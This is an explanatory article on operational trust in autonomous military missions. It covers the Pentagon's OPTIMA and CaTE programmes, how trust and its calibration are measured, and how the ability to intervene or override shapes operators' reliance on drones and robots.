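# Operational trust in autonomous military missions: how human intervention, oversight, feedback and expected behaviour affect it

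## What operational trust in mission autonomy means

Operational trust is the willingness of soldiers, pilots and commanders to rely on an autonomous system in a real mission, where they face risk and cannot fully know what the system will do. Engineers study how well such systems perform, and psychologists study what people believe about them. Operational trust concerns how well those beliefs match the system's performance when a mistake can kill. This matters to armed forces because they are giving autonomous systems more to do. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in August 2026 US soldiers at Fort Bragg tested autonomous trucks, robotic breaching equipment, drone swarms and mine detectors together to breach a defended obstacle.

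### One operator, four aircraft

Mission autonomy is a system's ability to choose and carry out the steps of a mission within limits that people have set. Suppose that four small uncrewed aircraft search a valley for a hidden missile launcher, under one operator in a vehicle several kilometres away. The operator draws the boundary of the search area, marks a village that the aircraft must not overfly, sets a time limit and starts the mission. Software then divides the valley among the aircraft and chooses their routes. It sends another aircraft for a second look where a camera has picked up something warm, and it redivides the search area when one aircraft turns back with a low battery. An ordinary autopilot, by contrast, only holds height and heading along a route that a person has drawn.

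Now suppose that a closer look means flying low enough for people on the ground to hear the aircraft and shoot at it. With the operator *in the loop*, the aircraft sends a request and circles until the operator approves. With the operator *on the loop*, it sends a notice and descends unless the operator cancels. The difference matters most when the operator is busy or the radio link fails, because an aircraft that receives no reply keeps circling in the first case and descends in the second.

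These terms describe control over a particular action, so one machine can combine them. The four aircraft might choose their own routes with the operator on the loop but still need approval for every descent. Oliverio noted that a counter-drone turret at Fort Bragg had a "human-authorized effector", where the effector is the part that acts on the target. A person is therefore in the loop for the shot, even if the turret does all the searching and tracking alone.

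Some engineers prefer a graded scale. Christopher Tschan, Amy O'Brien and Michael Langford of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space systems, adapted one from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in *Using Human-Machine Teaming to Accelerate Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy*, slides for a February 2023 workshop. It runs from level 0, fully manual, to level 5, at which the machine decides and acts without people. The human is in the loop at level 3 and on the loop at level 4. But levels 1 and 2 already require a person to authorise a sequence of steps or a whole activity, so the boundaries between levels are not entirely sharp.

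### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

Definitions of trust usually start from a 2004 paper by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, which describes it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. MITRE's *Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering* (2023) calls this the most broadly accepted definition for AI, robotics and autonomy. Uncertainty and vulnerability are both necessary. An operator who could check every square metre of the valley in person would not need to trust the aircraft, and neither would one who had nothing to lose if they missed the launcher.

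Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs and keeps to its limits, whatever anyone believes about it. It has more than one part, since aircraft that find launchers reliably may still stray over the village. Reliance is the observable act of letting the system do the task or following its advice. Writers have often treated reliance and trust as the same thing. *A Heuristic-Based Framework for Assessing Operator Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Jackson, Vincent and colleagues, 2015) uses "adoption of and reliance on the system" as its working definition of trust. This makes trust easier to measure, because researchers can count how often people switch a system on but cannot see an attitude. The definition fails whenever people use a machine for some reason other than trust.

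In the search mission, for example, suppose the aircraft's recognition software was trained on summer pictures and misses vehicles under snow. After thirty good summer missions, the operator sees no alert in January and reports the valley clear. The operator's trust and reliance are both high, even though the system is bad at finding vehicles under snow.

An operator may distrust excellent aircraft because one lost its link and crashed on the operator's only previous flight with them. The operator then steers each aircraft by hand and searches the video by eye, finding less than the software would have found. MITRE describes the general pattern, in which people refuse or work around a tool they distrust, regardless of how well it performs.

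Operators may also use a system they don't trust because they are ordered to. Suppose no crewed aircraft is available and the commander tells the operator to use the drones. The operator obeys but expects them to fail. A mission log would record full use of the system but not the operator's distrust. An operator may also have complete confidence in the drones when the rules for that area forbid their use.

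Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's trustworthiness in the conditions at hand. The definition includes the conditions because trust can be right on average yet wrong in each of them. Suppose the aircraft find 90 per cent of launchers on open ground and 50 per cent under trees, and half the launchers are in each. An operator who expects a 70 per cent success rate everywhere will trust the aircraft 20 percentage points too little in the open, and waste time checking ground that they have searched well. Under the trees, the same operator will trust them 20 points too much and pass over ground that needs another look. A single overall rating of trust would hide both errors.

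More trust is therefore not always better. An operator who distrusts the snow-blind aircraft in January is well calibrated, and training that raised this operator's confidence in it would do harm. According to MITRE, too much or too little trust can impair how people and machines work together.

### Who does the trusting

Other people besides the operator depend on the search. If the aircraft miss the launcher, the operator may be blamed, but may be far from where the missile lands. A commander who reads "valley clear" and sends a convoy through is staking the mission and other people's lives on that report. The soldiers in the convoy could be injured or killed. They have no screen, cannot cancel anything, and may not know that a machine did the search. The political leaders who approved the deployment risk provoking a neighbouring country if an aircraft crosses its border, and losing public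 support if civilians are killed.

These people also form their trust from different evidence. The operator has hours of direct use, the commander has test reports and the operator's account, and the soldiers in the convoy have the system's reputation in their unit. Trust can therefore pass from person to person without any new information about the machine. In *Development of a Real-Time Trust/Distrust Metric Using Interactive Hybrid Cognitive Task Analysis*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2023) noted a growing interest in how trust spreads through teams of people and autonomous agents.

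Pentagon officials have wanted all these groups to trust AI at once. Popular Science's *How do you make AI trustworthy?* listed the American public, officers in command and the people doing the fighting. More recently, Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, wrote that Air Force leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. Leaders largely handle the permissions, while the training is mostly for operators. A result about one group does not apply to another without further evidence, and the groups' attitudes can conflict. In the case above, the operator relies on the system reluctantly because the commander is confident in it.

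### OPTIMA and the attempt to quantify trust

The phrase "operational trust" was in military use by 2004, when Nicole Blatt put it in the title of a conference paper on the human side of networked warfare. A Pentagon initiative called Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy, or OPTIMA, did much to connect the phrase with autonomous systems. The initiative belonged to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, where Jaret Riddick, then principal director for autonomy, led it. It began with a two-day summit at Purdue University in June 2022, according to the National Security Innovation Network, a Pentagon programme office that works with universities and investors.

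Purdue University's *Purdue ICON hosts Summit on Trusted Autonomy with DoD* repeats the summit's official description, which referred to delivering trusted autonomy "as a product to serve as a battlefield asset". Participants were to help draw up a multi-year research and investment plan. The organisers wanted figures, and Shreyas Sundaram, an engineering professor at Purdue and one of the hosts, said, "We need to have numbers associated with it."

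The National Security Innovation Network's *Summit on Trusted Autonomy Research & Technology Agenda* (2022) assigns different questions about trust to separate sessions. One session covered how people perceive and trust autonomous systems, and how to measure and modify that trust. Another covered the trustworthiness of the machines. The last covered "bidirectional" trust, in which the machine also keeps an estimate of the person, and closed-loop methods that adjust trust on both sides during a mission. Purdue University's *Summit on Trusted Autonomy Research and Technology (START)* lists 68 attendees from academia, 23 from the Department of Defense, 12 from venture investment and 15 others. Together they produced more than 2,000 ideas. Most of the defence bodies listed are laboratories, research funders and headquarters offices. The list includes no combat units, which is a notable gap because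 the summit was trying to define what those units need.

Riddick explained the aim more fully that September, in remarks reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon may take a page out of Tesla’s playbook*. He wanted trust treated as "a quantifiable asset on the battlefield" rather than as an emotion, with metrics that would vary by system and mission. Developers would design to the metrics, and the Pentagon would use them to decide what to buy. He said neuroscientists had told him that nobody can measure trust, and others had pointed out that the word has hundreds of definitions. He replied that he meant operational trust and mission autonomy in particular.

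That reply answers part of the objection. Narrowing the term to a type of mission makes it possible to say what a metric should predict, such as whether operators will hand over the search when they should, but it does not show that any metric succeeds. Treating trust as a product is also problematic, because trust is an attitude of the user. A supplier can deliver only a trustworthy machine and evidence that it is one. Riddick's own example illustrates this. In "shadow mode", a practice he borrowed from the carmaker Tesla, an algorithm runs in the background of a vehicle without controlling it, and engineers examine how it would have performed. The data measure the algorithm's trustworthiness, but not whether a sergeant believes the data.

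Public work under the OPTIMA name stayed at an early stage. The Pentagon office paid for the vision that Tschan and colleagues presented in their slides, a software teammate that learns a job by watching people do it. Their prototype was at level 0 of their scale, and they demonstrated it on a toy problem in which Little Red Riding Hood must tell a wolf from a grandmother, then on recognising images and detecting drones. In July 2023, a group at the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, which had helped to run the summit, published the conference paper *Designing for Trust* (Rigsbee, Basantis and colleagues, 2023). It proposes a human-centred method for beginning to identify metrics of operational trust in mission autonomy, drawing on research into design, group brainstorming and trust in automation. The paper has had little influence so far, with no citations counted on its publisher's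 page by February 2025.

The name OPTIMA rarely appears in public sources after that summer, though the Pentagon does not appear to have announced an end to it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on 'calibrated trust' in AI* reported that in August 2023 the same office was preparing a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, or CaTE, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, with about $20 million. The new centre took up much the same problem, and its name emphasised the match between trust and trustworthiness. Neither that report nor the university's April 2024 announcement, *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, mentions OPTIMA, so calling CaTE its official successor would go too far. The announcement does say that no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI, so the numbers that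 the Purdue summit's organisers had asked for almost two years earlier were still missing.

CaTE has since produced studies of soldiers, such as *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), and advice for developers, such as *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025), which covers preparing data. Riddick has since moved to a research centre at Georgetown University, and Kimberly Sablon, the official responsible for CaTE, joined the nonprofit Riverside Research in May 2025, according to GovConWire (2025). In November 2025 the Pentagon cut its list of critical technology areas from 14 to six. "Trusted AI and autonomy" is no longer a separate area, though DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pares down list of critical emerging technology areas* suggested that the work could continue under the new heading of applied artificial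 intelligence.

### Three proposed influences

Researchers and officials commonly name human control, feedback and expected behaviour as three things that shape operational trust. People may rely on the aircraft more readily if they can stop or redirect them, and if someone has a standing duty to authorise and watch the mission. Feedback gives operators better grounds for deciding when to rely on the aircraft, because they can see what the aircraft are doing and their corrections change what the aircraft do next. Expected behaviour is the degree to which the aircraft do what their users predicted. Jackson and colleagues state in a slide heading that mismatched expectations lead to a lack of trust.

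Each of these claims needs testing for whether the influence changes trust and, separately, whether it changes calibration. A cancel button might make the operator more willing to send the aircraft over the wooded side of the valley, where they find only half the launchers, so trust would rise but calibration would get worse. For the operator who steers everything by hand, the same button might raise trust to the level that the aircraft's performance justifies. An experiment that reports only a rise in trust therefore doesn't show whether calibration improved.

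How researchers measure trust also matters. Civilian volunteers who rate a simulated aircraft on a questionnaire have nothing at stake, so their answers may be a poor guide to what a commander will do with a convoy waiting. A change in what trained operators hand over to the machine is much stronger evidence if the machine's real success rate in those conditions is on record, but such evidence is much harder to get.

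## How operational trust is measured

Researchers infer trust from what people report, what they do and how their bodies react, because they cannot observe it directly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the published methods into these three groups. In the launcher search, an experimenter might ask the operator to rate their trust in the aircraft after the flight, count how often the operator replays video that the software has marked as empty, or record the operator's heart rate during the flight. These measures often disagree, and none of them alone shows whether the operator's trust was justified.

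### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a guide for defence testers, counts more than 60 trust surveys for automation, robots and computers, and warns that their quality varies widely. Some produce a single score for how much a person trusts a system, while others split trust into parts, which helps to explain the score. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), for example, has nine items covering how well users understand a system and how well they think it performs. According to *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), defence testers needed such a questionnaire because they could previously learn about trust only by watching whether people relied on a machine.

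A questionnaire can reveal only what people are aware of and willing to report. Researchers usually hand it out after the task, and *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* points out that memory and the outcome can then affect the answers. An operator who spent ten anxious minutes watching the aircraft under the trees and then saw them find the launcher may report having been confident throughout.

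Behavioural measures avoid that problem because they come from the mission itself. Researchers count how often people follow advice, check it, override it or hand a task over, and how long they take to decide. These measures assume, as *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* describes, that people who trust a system follow it more and supervise it less. But *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* cautions against treating reliance as trust, and the operator who used the drones only under orders shows why. Overrides are also ambiguous. An operator who cancels a descent may distrust the aircraft, or may trust it completely but have just heard on the radio that an ambulance is on the road below.

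Researchers can continuously record bodily signals such as skin conductance (a measure of sweating), electrical activity in the brain, eye movements and heart rate without asking the operator anything. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that lower skin conductance goes with greater trust, and suggests that lower conductance reflects less mental effort and arousal. But arousal can also change for reasons other than trust, since an operator on a military mission may be calm out of boredom or tense because of incoming fire. Researchers have to compare a signal with a questionnaire or with behaviour to show that it reflects trust, so the signal cannot settle a disagreement between those two.

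Razin and Alexander repeat the usual advice to combine methods, but this works only if we can explain why their results differ. *Trust in automation*, the 2004 paper by Lee and See behind the most common definition of trust, offers an explanation. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, which is an attitude towards it. Trust then shapes an intention, which leads to an act. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can also affect whether the operator acts, so an operator may trust a system and intend to use it but never get the chance to switch it on. The questionnaire would then show trust and the mission log would show no use, though both were accurate.

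Some experiments have found a gap between what people report about a system and how much they rely on it. In one, described in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how much they used it. In another, people answered comprehension questions with help from a conversational bot, and their stated trust differed so much from their behaviour that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox". Other studies found a close match. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* concludes that trust and reliance generally rise together, but that the strength of the link varies widely.

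### Live ratings compared with behaviour

If part of the disagreement comes from timing, asking about trust during the task should reduce it. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) tried this with a simulated search and rescue mission in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*. They analysed data from 28 adults, of whom 11 had served in the military and five had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators. Each participant flew four 12-minute missions over Houston after an imaginary tornado, using four or eight drones to find survivors and bring them supplies.

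Software suggested flight paths, switching every three minutes between good suggestions and poor ones that might send a drone out of the search area or through smoke. The researchers did not tell participants about the switch. Participants rated their trust in the suggestions from 1 to 5 by pressing a key, either when a prompt flashed or whenever their view changed. The researchers compared the latest rating with what the participant did next. They treated accepting a suggestion unread as a sign of high trust, reading it first as a sign of moderately low trust, and rejecting it unread as a sign of very low trust.

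People accepted unread suggestions more often when they had reported higher trust, with an effect size of 0.26, slightly below the 0.3 that researchers conventionally call medium. This is useful evidence that people can report trust without abandoning the task, although many ignored the prompts until a researcher reminded them.

The software presented 841 sets of suggestions, but these give limited evidence about trust. Participants read 81 per cent of the sets before deciding. They rejected 96 sets unread and accepted only 23 unread, so the clearest sign of high trust, accepting suggestions without reading them, appeared less than once per person on average. Reading a suggestion took little effort, so participants might have done it out of ordinary care rather than distrust. The researchers thought the workload was too low and proposed raising it so that participants would have to neglect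 something else to check the suggestions.

Hartzler and colleagues also cite acceptance rates as support. Participants who read the suggestions accepted 71 per cent of the good ones and 26 per cent of the poor ones. But by the researchers' own account, a choice made after reading depends on interpreting the information, not on trust. The figures show that people could recognise a bad route on a map. Trust ratings did not correlate meaningfully with participants' performance in the mission, which is unsurprising because they could check nearly everything and mistakes hurt nobody.

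### Calibration and resolution

Even perfect agreement between ratings and behaviour would leave out the machine, and calibration depends on how well it performs in each condition.

Suppose a system succeeds in 90 per cent of missions in clear weather and 60 per cent in dust, and flies equally often in both, so its overall success rate is 75 per cent. Operator A expects 75 per cent in all weathers. Operator B expects 88 per cent in clear weather and 58 per cent in dust. A's expectation matches the overall rate but is 15 points too low in clear weather and 15 points too high in dust. B's expectations are two points too low in both conditions, and therefore two points too low on average.

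Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how precisely trust reflects different levels of capability. When dust lowers the system's success rate by 30 points, B's expectation falls by the same amount. A's expectation does not change, so A's trust has no resolution.

An operator can have good resolution but poor calibration. Operator C expects 65 per cent in clear weather and 35 per cent in dust. The difference between these estimates is right, but both are 25 points too low. Operator D expects 100 and 50 per cent, and so overestimates the effect of the weather. To see how these errors affect mission success, suppose a crewed aircraft is also available and succeeds 70 per cent of the time in any weather, and each operator picks the option they expect to do better.

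| Operator | Expected success, clear / dust | Average error | Size of error in each mission | Successes in 100 missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% / 75% | 0 points | 15 points | 75 |
| B | 88% / 58% | −2 points | 2 points | 80 |
| C | 65% / 35% | −25 points | 25 points | 70 |
| D | 100% / 50% | 0 points | 10 points | 80 |

A always sends the autonomous system and C never does. B and D send it only in clear weather, which is the best policy available. A log of their choices would not distinguish B from D, even though D's expectations are much less accurate than B's. If the crewed aircraft's success rate fell to 55 per cent, B would correctly send the autonomous system in dust, while D would wrongly keep it on the ground.

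Lee and See add the property of specificity. Trust has functional specificity if it applies to particular functions, as when an operator trusts the navigation but not the target recognition. It has temporal specificity if it follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's capability. If dust blows in halfway through a flight, an operator's trust should fall at that point, but a single rating after landing could not show whether it did.

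*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 publications that tried to calibrate people's trust and found three ways of measuring success. Most commonly, researchers checked whether people rated a reliable system higher than an unreliable one. Operator C would pass that test despite underrating the system in all weathers. Others calculated how closely trust rose and fell with reliability, and C and D would both do well on that measure. The third method was to work out the ideal amount of reliance and measure how far people departed from it. This comes closest to what a commander cares about, but D would pass, and people may also rely on a machine just to save themselves work. Only 18 of the papers included a behavioural measure of this kind.

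Trust ratings and performance are measured on different scales, so a rating of 4 out of 5 does not predict 80 per cent success. In the experiment by Hartzler and colleagues, trust ratings during the first three minutes averaged 2.98 when the suggestions were good and 2.66 when they were poor. Nobody can say how much the ratings should have differed, although a third of a point seems small when poor advice might fly a drone through smoke. Asking operators for the success rate they expect would put trust and performance on one scale. But researchers would learn less, because an operator can expect the aircraft to find the launcher and still doubt that they will stay away from the village.

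### The US Army's study of 114 soldiers

CaTE, the centre that the Pentagon set up to measure calibrated trust, was supposed to fill this gap. In April 2025 it published a guidebook by Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice. The guidebook recommends ways to develop and test lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, with an emphasis on system trustworthiness and operator trust, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026). These recommendations do not yet amount to an agreed measure. In September 2025, DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for officials who test systems during development, still listed as a difficulty that the department's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are neither comprehensive nor mature.

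CaTE's most direct attempt to measure soldiers' trust came from an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey. Mezzacappa and colleagues argued that existing questionnaires were based mainly on data from civilians, or from young military personnel with little experience of soldiers' operations, and missed what is distinctive about trusting a weapon in battle. They collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six kinds of event.

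| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When researchers asked about trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks, with no robots and then with the robots expected in 2030 and 2040 | After each scenario |
| Live-drop demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone capabilities, handled the equipment and heard explanations of failures | After each of the four demonstrations |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot | After using them |
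| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks with simulated munitions | Before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions (11 soldiers who used the armed drone) |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises | Before and after training, and after the exercises |
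| Live-fire event | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from a drone; 6 worked with an armed four-legged robot | Before and after training, and after hands-on use |

The researchers studied trust in an unusual range of settings. At the table-top exercise, soldiers judged machines they could only imagine, up to eight armed robots and ten lethal drones in the 2040 version, while at the live-fire event they handled real machines. The researchers used what went wrong in the early exercises to build the virtual environment, so the simulated machines and their operators made errors that had happened in the field. The researchers also attached audio recorders and body cameras to soldiers and spent a month with units, from before training until after the mock battles.

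The drone part of the live-fire event had the best design for studying calibration. The researchers assigned the 18 soldiers to three groups in which the drone succeeded at different rates, which would have let them check whether trust followed performance, but the exercise ended when all three drones broke. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users aligned its sights and completed a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the drone failure an important data point on soldiers' trust, but their paper gives no trust results for this event or any other. Readers therefore cannot tell whether trust collapsed or whether soldiers blamed the three fragile prototypes and still trusted the idea. Those results could be important, since few researchers see what happens to trust when every machine in an exercise fails.

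The paper does report a test of the questionnaire. The team wrote it with advice from people at the West Point military academy, including a major and a sergeant first class. In it, soldiers had to choose between the machine and a "battle buddy" for jobs where an error could cause casualties, such as giving covering fire, guarding a flank or avoiding shooting at their own side. The researchers ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. If the questionnaire measured trust well, these groups should correspond to recognisable parts of trust.

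An analysis of the questionnaire answers produced four factors. One concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because it consisted of positively worded questions about trust that counted negatively in the model. According to the paper, this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust, and some questions may have been confusing or asked two things at once. The sample may also have contributed to the problem, because the answers came from the force-on-force, engineering and virtual events, which together had 67 places for soldiers, a small number for a four-factor model.

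This result limits what anyone can claim from the project so far. The team was still analysing its recordings when the paper appeared. Even if it later publishes average scores for each event, they will be hard to interpret until a revised questionnaire is internally consistent.

### What predicts trust

Because single studies are this small, researchers pool results in meta-analyses. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) combined 2,185 effect sizes from 338 studies. Its figures concern trust between people and apply to machines only by analogy. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, and treats 0.25 as medium and 0.40 or more as large.

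Some of the factors resemble the three influences on operational trust. Communication and transparency both relate to feedback. Communication had a correlation of 0.34 with how trustworthy people judged someone to be, across 42 samples, and transparency had a correlation of 0.48, but from only two samples. The nearest factors to expected behaviour are reliability, at 0.32 across 11 samples, and shared mental models, at 0.42 across 33. Shared mental models are a common understanding of the task and of each other's part in it. The researchers searched for studies of reliability and predictability under one heading, which is awkward here because a machine that fails the same way every time is predictable but not reliable.

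None of the factors covers the ability to stop or overrule the person being trusted, so the analysis provides no evidence on human intervention or oversight. It also has little evidence on danger, since only three samples related risk to judgements of trustworthiness, and they showed no clear link.

The same research group has published separate meta-analyses on machines, including one on automation led by Kristin Schaefer in 2016 and one on robots led by Peter Hancock in 2021, which extended earlier work. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* reports that the earlier work on robots found trust to be most strongly associated with the robot's own characteristics, above all its performance, and less with characteristics of the person and the surroundings. This is mildly reassuring, since people ought to trust a machine that performs well, but it doesn't show that their trust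 is calibrated. Trust could rise with performance across many studies while remaining far too high or too low in each, as operator C's does.

### Showing that a factor improves calibration

A study that reports only average trust can miss an improvement in calibration. Suppose researchers test whether a cancel button improves calibration by giving one to a group of people like operator A, who expect 75 per cent success in all weathers. If the group's expectation rises to 85 per cent, its error shrinks from 15 points to five in clear weather but grows from 15 to 25 in dust. The average error is still 15 points, so trust has risen without any improvement in calibration. If the group instead came to expect 88 per cent in clear weather and 62 per cent in dust, its average trust would stay at 75 per cent while its error fell to two points in both conditions.

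A convincing experiment therefore has to vary both who gets the button and how well the system performs. Researchers must assign the button at random, since operators who ask for one may already differ from those who don't. They must also know the system's real success rate in each condition. Calibration has improved if trust rises where it was too low and falls where it was too high. Wischnewski and colleagues applied a similar standard in their review, excluding studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation.

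Much military research on trust aims to find out whether people will accept a system. *Technology Trust* (Anderson and Mun, 2021) describes an experiment planned for the US Navy's postgraduate school, in which people would have a low, middle or high level of control over a system. The experiment would measure how useful and easy to use they found the system and whether they intended to use it. These measures would help a programme office that wants troops to adopt new equipment, but they could not show whether having more control had made people too willing to use a poor system.

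Intervention also complicates measurement because it can change the success rate as well as trust. If operators with a cancel button catch and correct a third of the failures in dust, the success rate there rises from 60 to about 73 per cent. Operator A's expectation of 75 per cent, which was 15 points too high for the machine alone, is then nearly correct for the machine and operator together. Researchers have to measure the pair's performance and ask people about the pair, or they will mistake justified confidence for overtrust.

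Trust measurements also depend on who takes part. The studies reviewed by Wischnewski and colleagues all took place online or in laboratories, not in the field. At least 29 of the laboratory studies recruited students, and eight recruited experts. Survey experiments with cadets reach people closer to the job, but they measure stated willingness to use a weapon rather than actual use. The Army's live-fire event had soldiers, real machines and groups with different success rates. To test a cancel button there, the researchers would have needed to give it to half of each group, ask every soldier before each drop how likely the drop was to succeed, and record who then chose to use the drone. They would also have needed enough spare drones to finish the test.

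## Human intervention: the power to stop, correct or take over

Human intervention means that a person stops, corrects, redirects or takes over from an autonomous system during a mission. A cancel button allows only one of these actions, and the operator of the four search aircraft may need others. Each requires different knowledge and leaves the operator a different amount of time, so evidence that one affects trust may not apply to the rest.

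### Kinds of intervention

| Kind | Example in the launcher search | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Refuses a descent before it begins | Enough information to judge the request |
| Abort | Cancels a descent already under way | Time, and a safe alternative for the aircraft |
| Correction | Tells the software that a warm object is a tractor | Knowledge that the software lacks |
| Takeover | Flies one aircraft by hand | Flying skill, live video and a fast link |
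| Change of autonomy level | Makes every aircraft request approval before descending | A judgement about the conditions ahead |

An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so an abort needs a safe alternative, and the usual one may be wrong. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a case from discussions with the US Navy. A drone searching for someone who has fallen overboard would normally fly home when its battery runs low. If it has found the person and no rescuers are near, the software disables the return flight so that the drone lands in the water and serves as a beacon. An operator who re-enabled the return flight out of habit might remove the only marker of the person's position.

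The same paper covers corrections and changes of autonomy level in a river rescue. A responder can tell the drones when the rescue boat will really arrive, which may change whether they deliver a float. An operator who has seen a drone identify objects accurately can let it track a possible victim without confirmation, and can withdraw that permission in weather for which developers did not train its vision software. Agrawal and colleagues state that people tend to set autonomy levels according to their trust. Their design study did not measure trust, but if they are right, trust affects how people use the power to intervene, in addition to any effect that power has on trust.

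### Having the option and using it

Being able to intervene may make an operator more willing to send the aircraft, whereas cancelling a descent often means that the operator doubts that particular decision. Suppose that operators with a cancel button send the aircraft on all 20 of their missions and cancel a descent on three, while operators without a button send it on only 12 of 20. The group with the button intervenes more but also relies on the aircraft more. A researcher who studied only that group might find that the people who cancel most trust the aircraft least, and wrongly conclude that the button lowers trust.

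A correction may even express trust. A responder may update the boat's arrival time because they expect the drones to use it well. And an operator who never intervenes may be too busy to see what the aircraft are doing.

### The argument for an override

The usual argument for giving people an override has two premises:

1. People accept a risk more readily when they can limit the loss.
2. An override limits the loss.

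The argument's conclusion is that an override makes people more willing to delegate a task to the machine. But their willingness depends on what they believe the override can do, which may differ from the protection it provides. A disconnected button could make an operator more willing to send the aircraft if the operator thought it worked, and a working button would have no effect on an operator who didn't know about it. So even if both premises are true, willingness may rise by much more or much less than the protection justifies.

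### Whether control makes people more willing to delegate

The best-known evidence comes from civilians making forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) studied people's tendency to reject an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes. In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and earned up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who could only use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose the model, compared with 76 per cent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent of those who could overrule half of the forecasts.

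The next experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could change a model's forecasts. When they could not change them at all, 47 per cent chose to use the model. That share was 71 per cent when they could change forecasts by up to either 10 or five percentiles, and 68 per cent when the limit was two. People seemed to want some control but to care little how much they had. If soldiers respond in the same way, a button that prevents few losses could raise their willingness to use an autonomous system about as much as one that prevents many.

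Other researchers have mostly found the same effect, though not always as clearly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) used forecasts of bicycle rentals. Of the participants given the choice, 73.9 per cent chose the model when they could adjust it, compared with 51.1 per cent when they could not. The working paper *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* also found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could change its output, but influence over its design had little effect. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly confirmed the earlier findings and reported problems reproducing them.

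The effect of being able to intervene may also depend on what people can choose instead of the automated system. In an experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people, most of them students, chose between advice from an algorithm and advice from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time when they could not adjust the advice, and only seven percentage points more often when they could.

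These studies are good evidence that control makes people more willing to delegate, but they test only one kind of intervention. Participants corrected numbers with no enemy and no deadline, and the most they could lose was a small bonus. Nobody had to abort an action under way or take over a moving aircraft.

### Whether an override limits the loss

An override can prevent failures, but it also lets people halt missions that would have succeeded. Suppose that a mission fails 10 per cent of the time and that each failure costs 100 units. The operator catches 60 per cent of failures in time to prevent the whole loss, but also wrongly halts 15 per cent of good runs, at a cost of 20 each. The average gain per mission is:

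gain = (failure rate × catch rate × loss) − (success rate × wrong-halt rate × cost of a halt)

The override prevents 0.10 × 0.60 × 100 = 6 units of expected loss per mission and adds 0.90 × 0.15 × 20 = 2.7 through wrong halts. The net gain of 3.3 lowers the expected loss from 10 to 6.7. If a poor radio link delays commands and halves the catch rate to 30 per cent, the gain shrinks to 0.3. The loss from wrong halts stays at 2.7 here because a late command can still spoil a good run.

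| Case | Losses prevented | Cost of wrong halts | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good link, 10% of missions fail | 6.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Poor link, 10% of missions fail | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Good link, 4% of missions fail | 2.4 | 2.9 | −0.5 |

In the last case, the machine is better but the operator halts good runs as often as before, so the override does more harm than good. With a good link, this happens once the failure rate drops below about 5 per cent. An operator who keeps intervening at the old rate after an upgrade could cancel part of the improvement.

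The example also shows how an override can lead to too much trust. Suppose the commander will accept an expected loss of up to 8 units. The commander should accept the mission with an override and a good link, but refuse it without an override. The commander should also refuse it with a poor link, because the expected loss is then 9.7. A commander who knows about the override but not that the link is poor will send the aircraft anyway.

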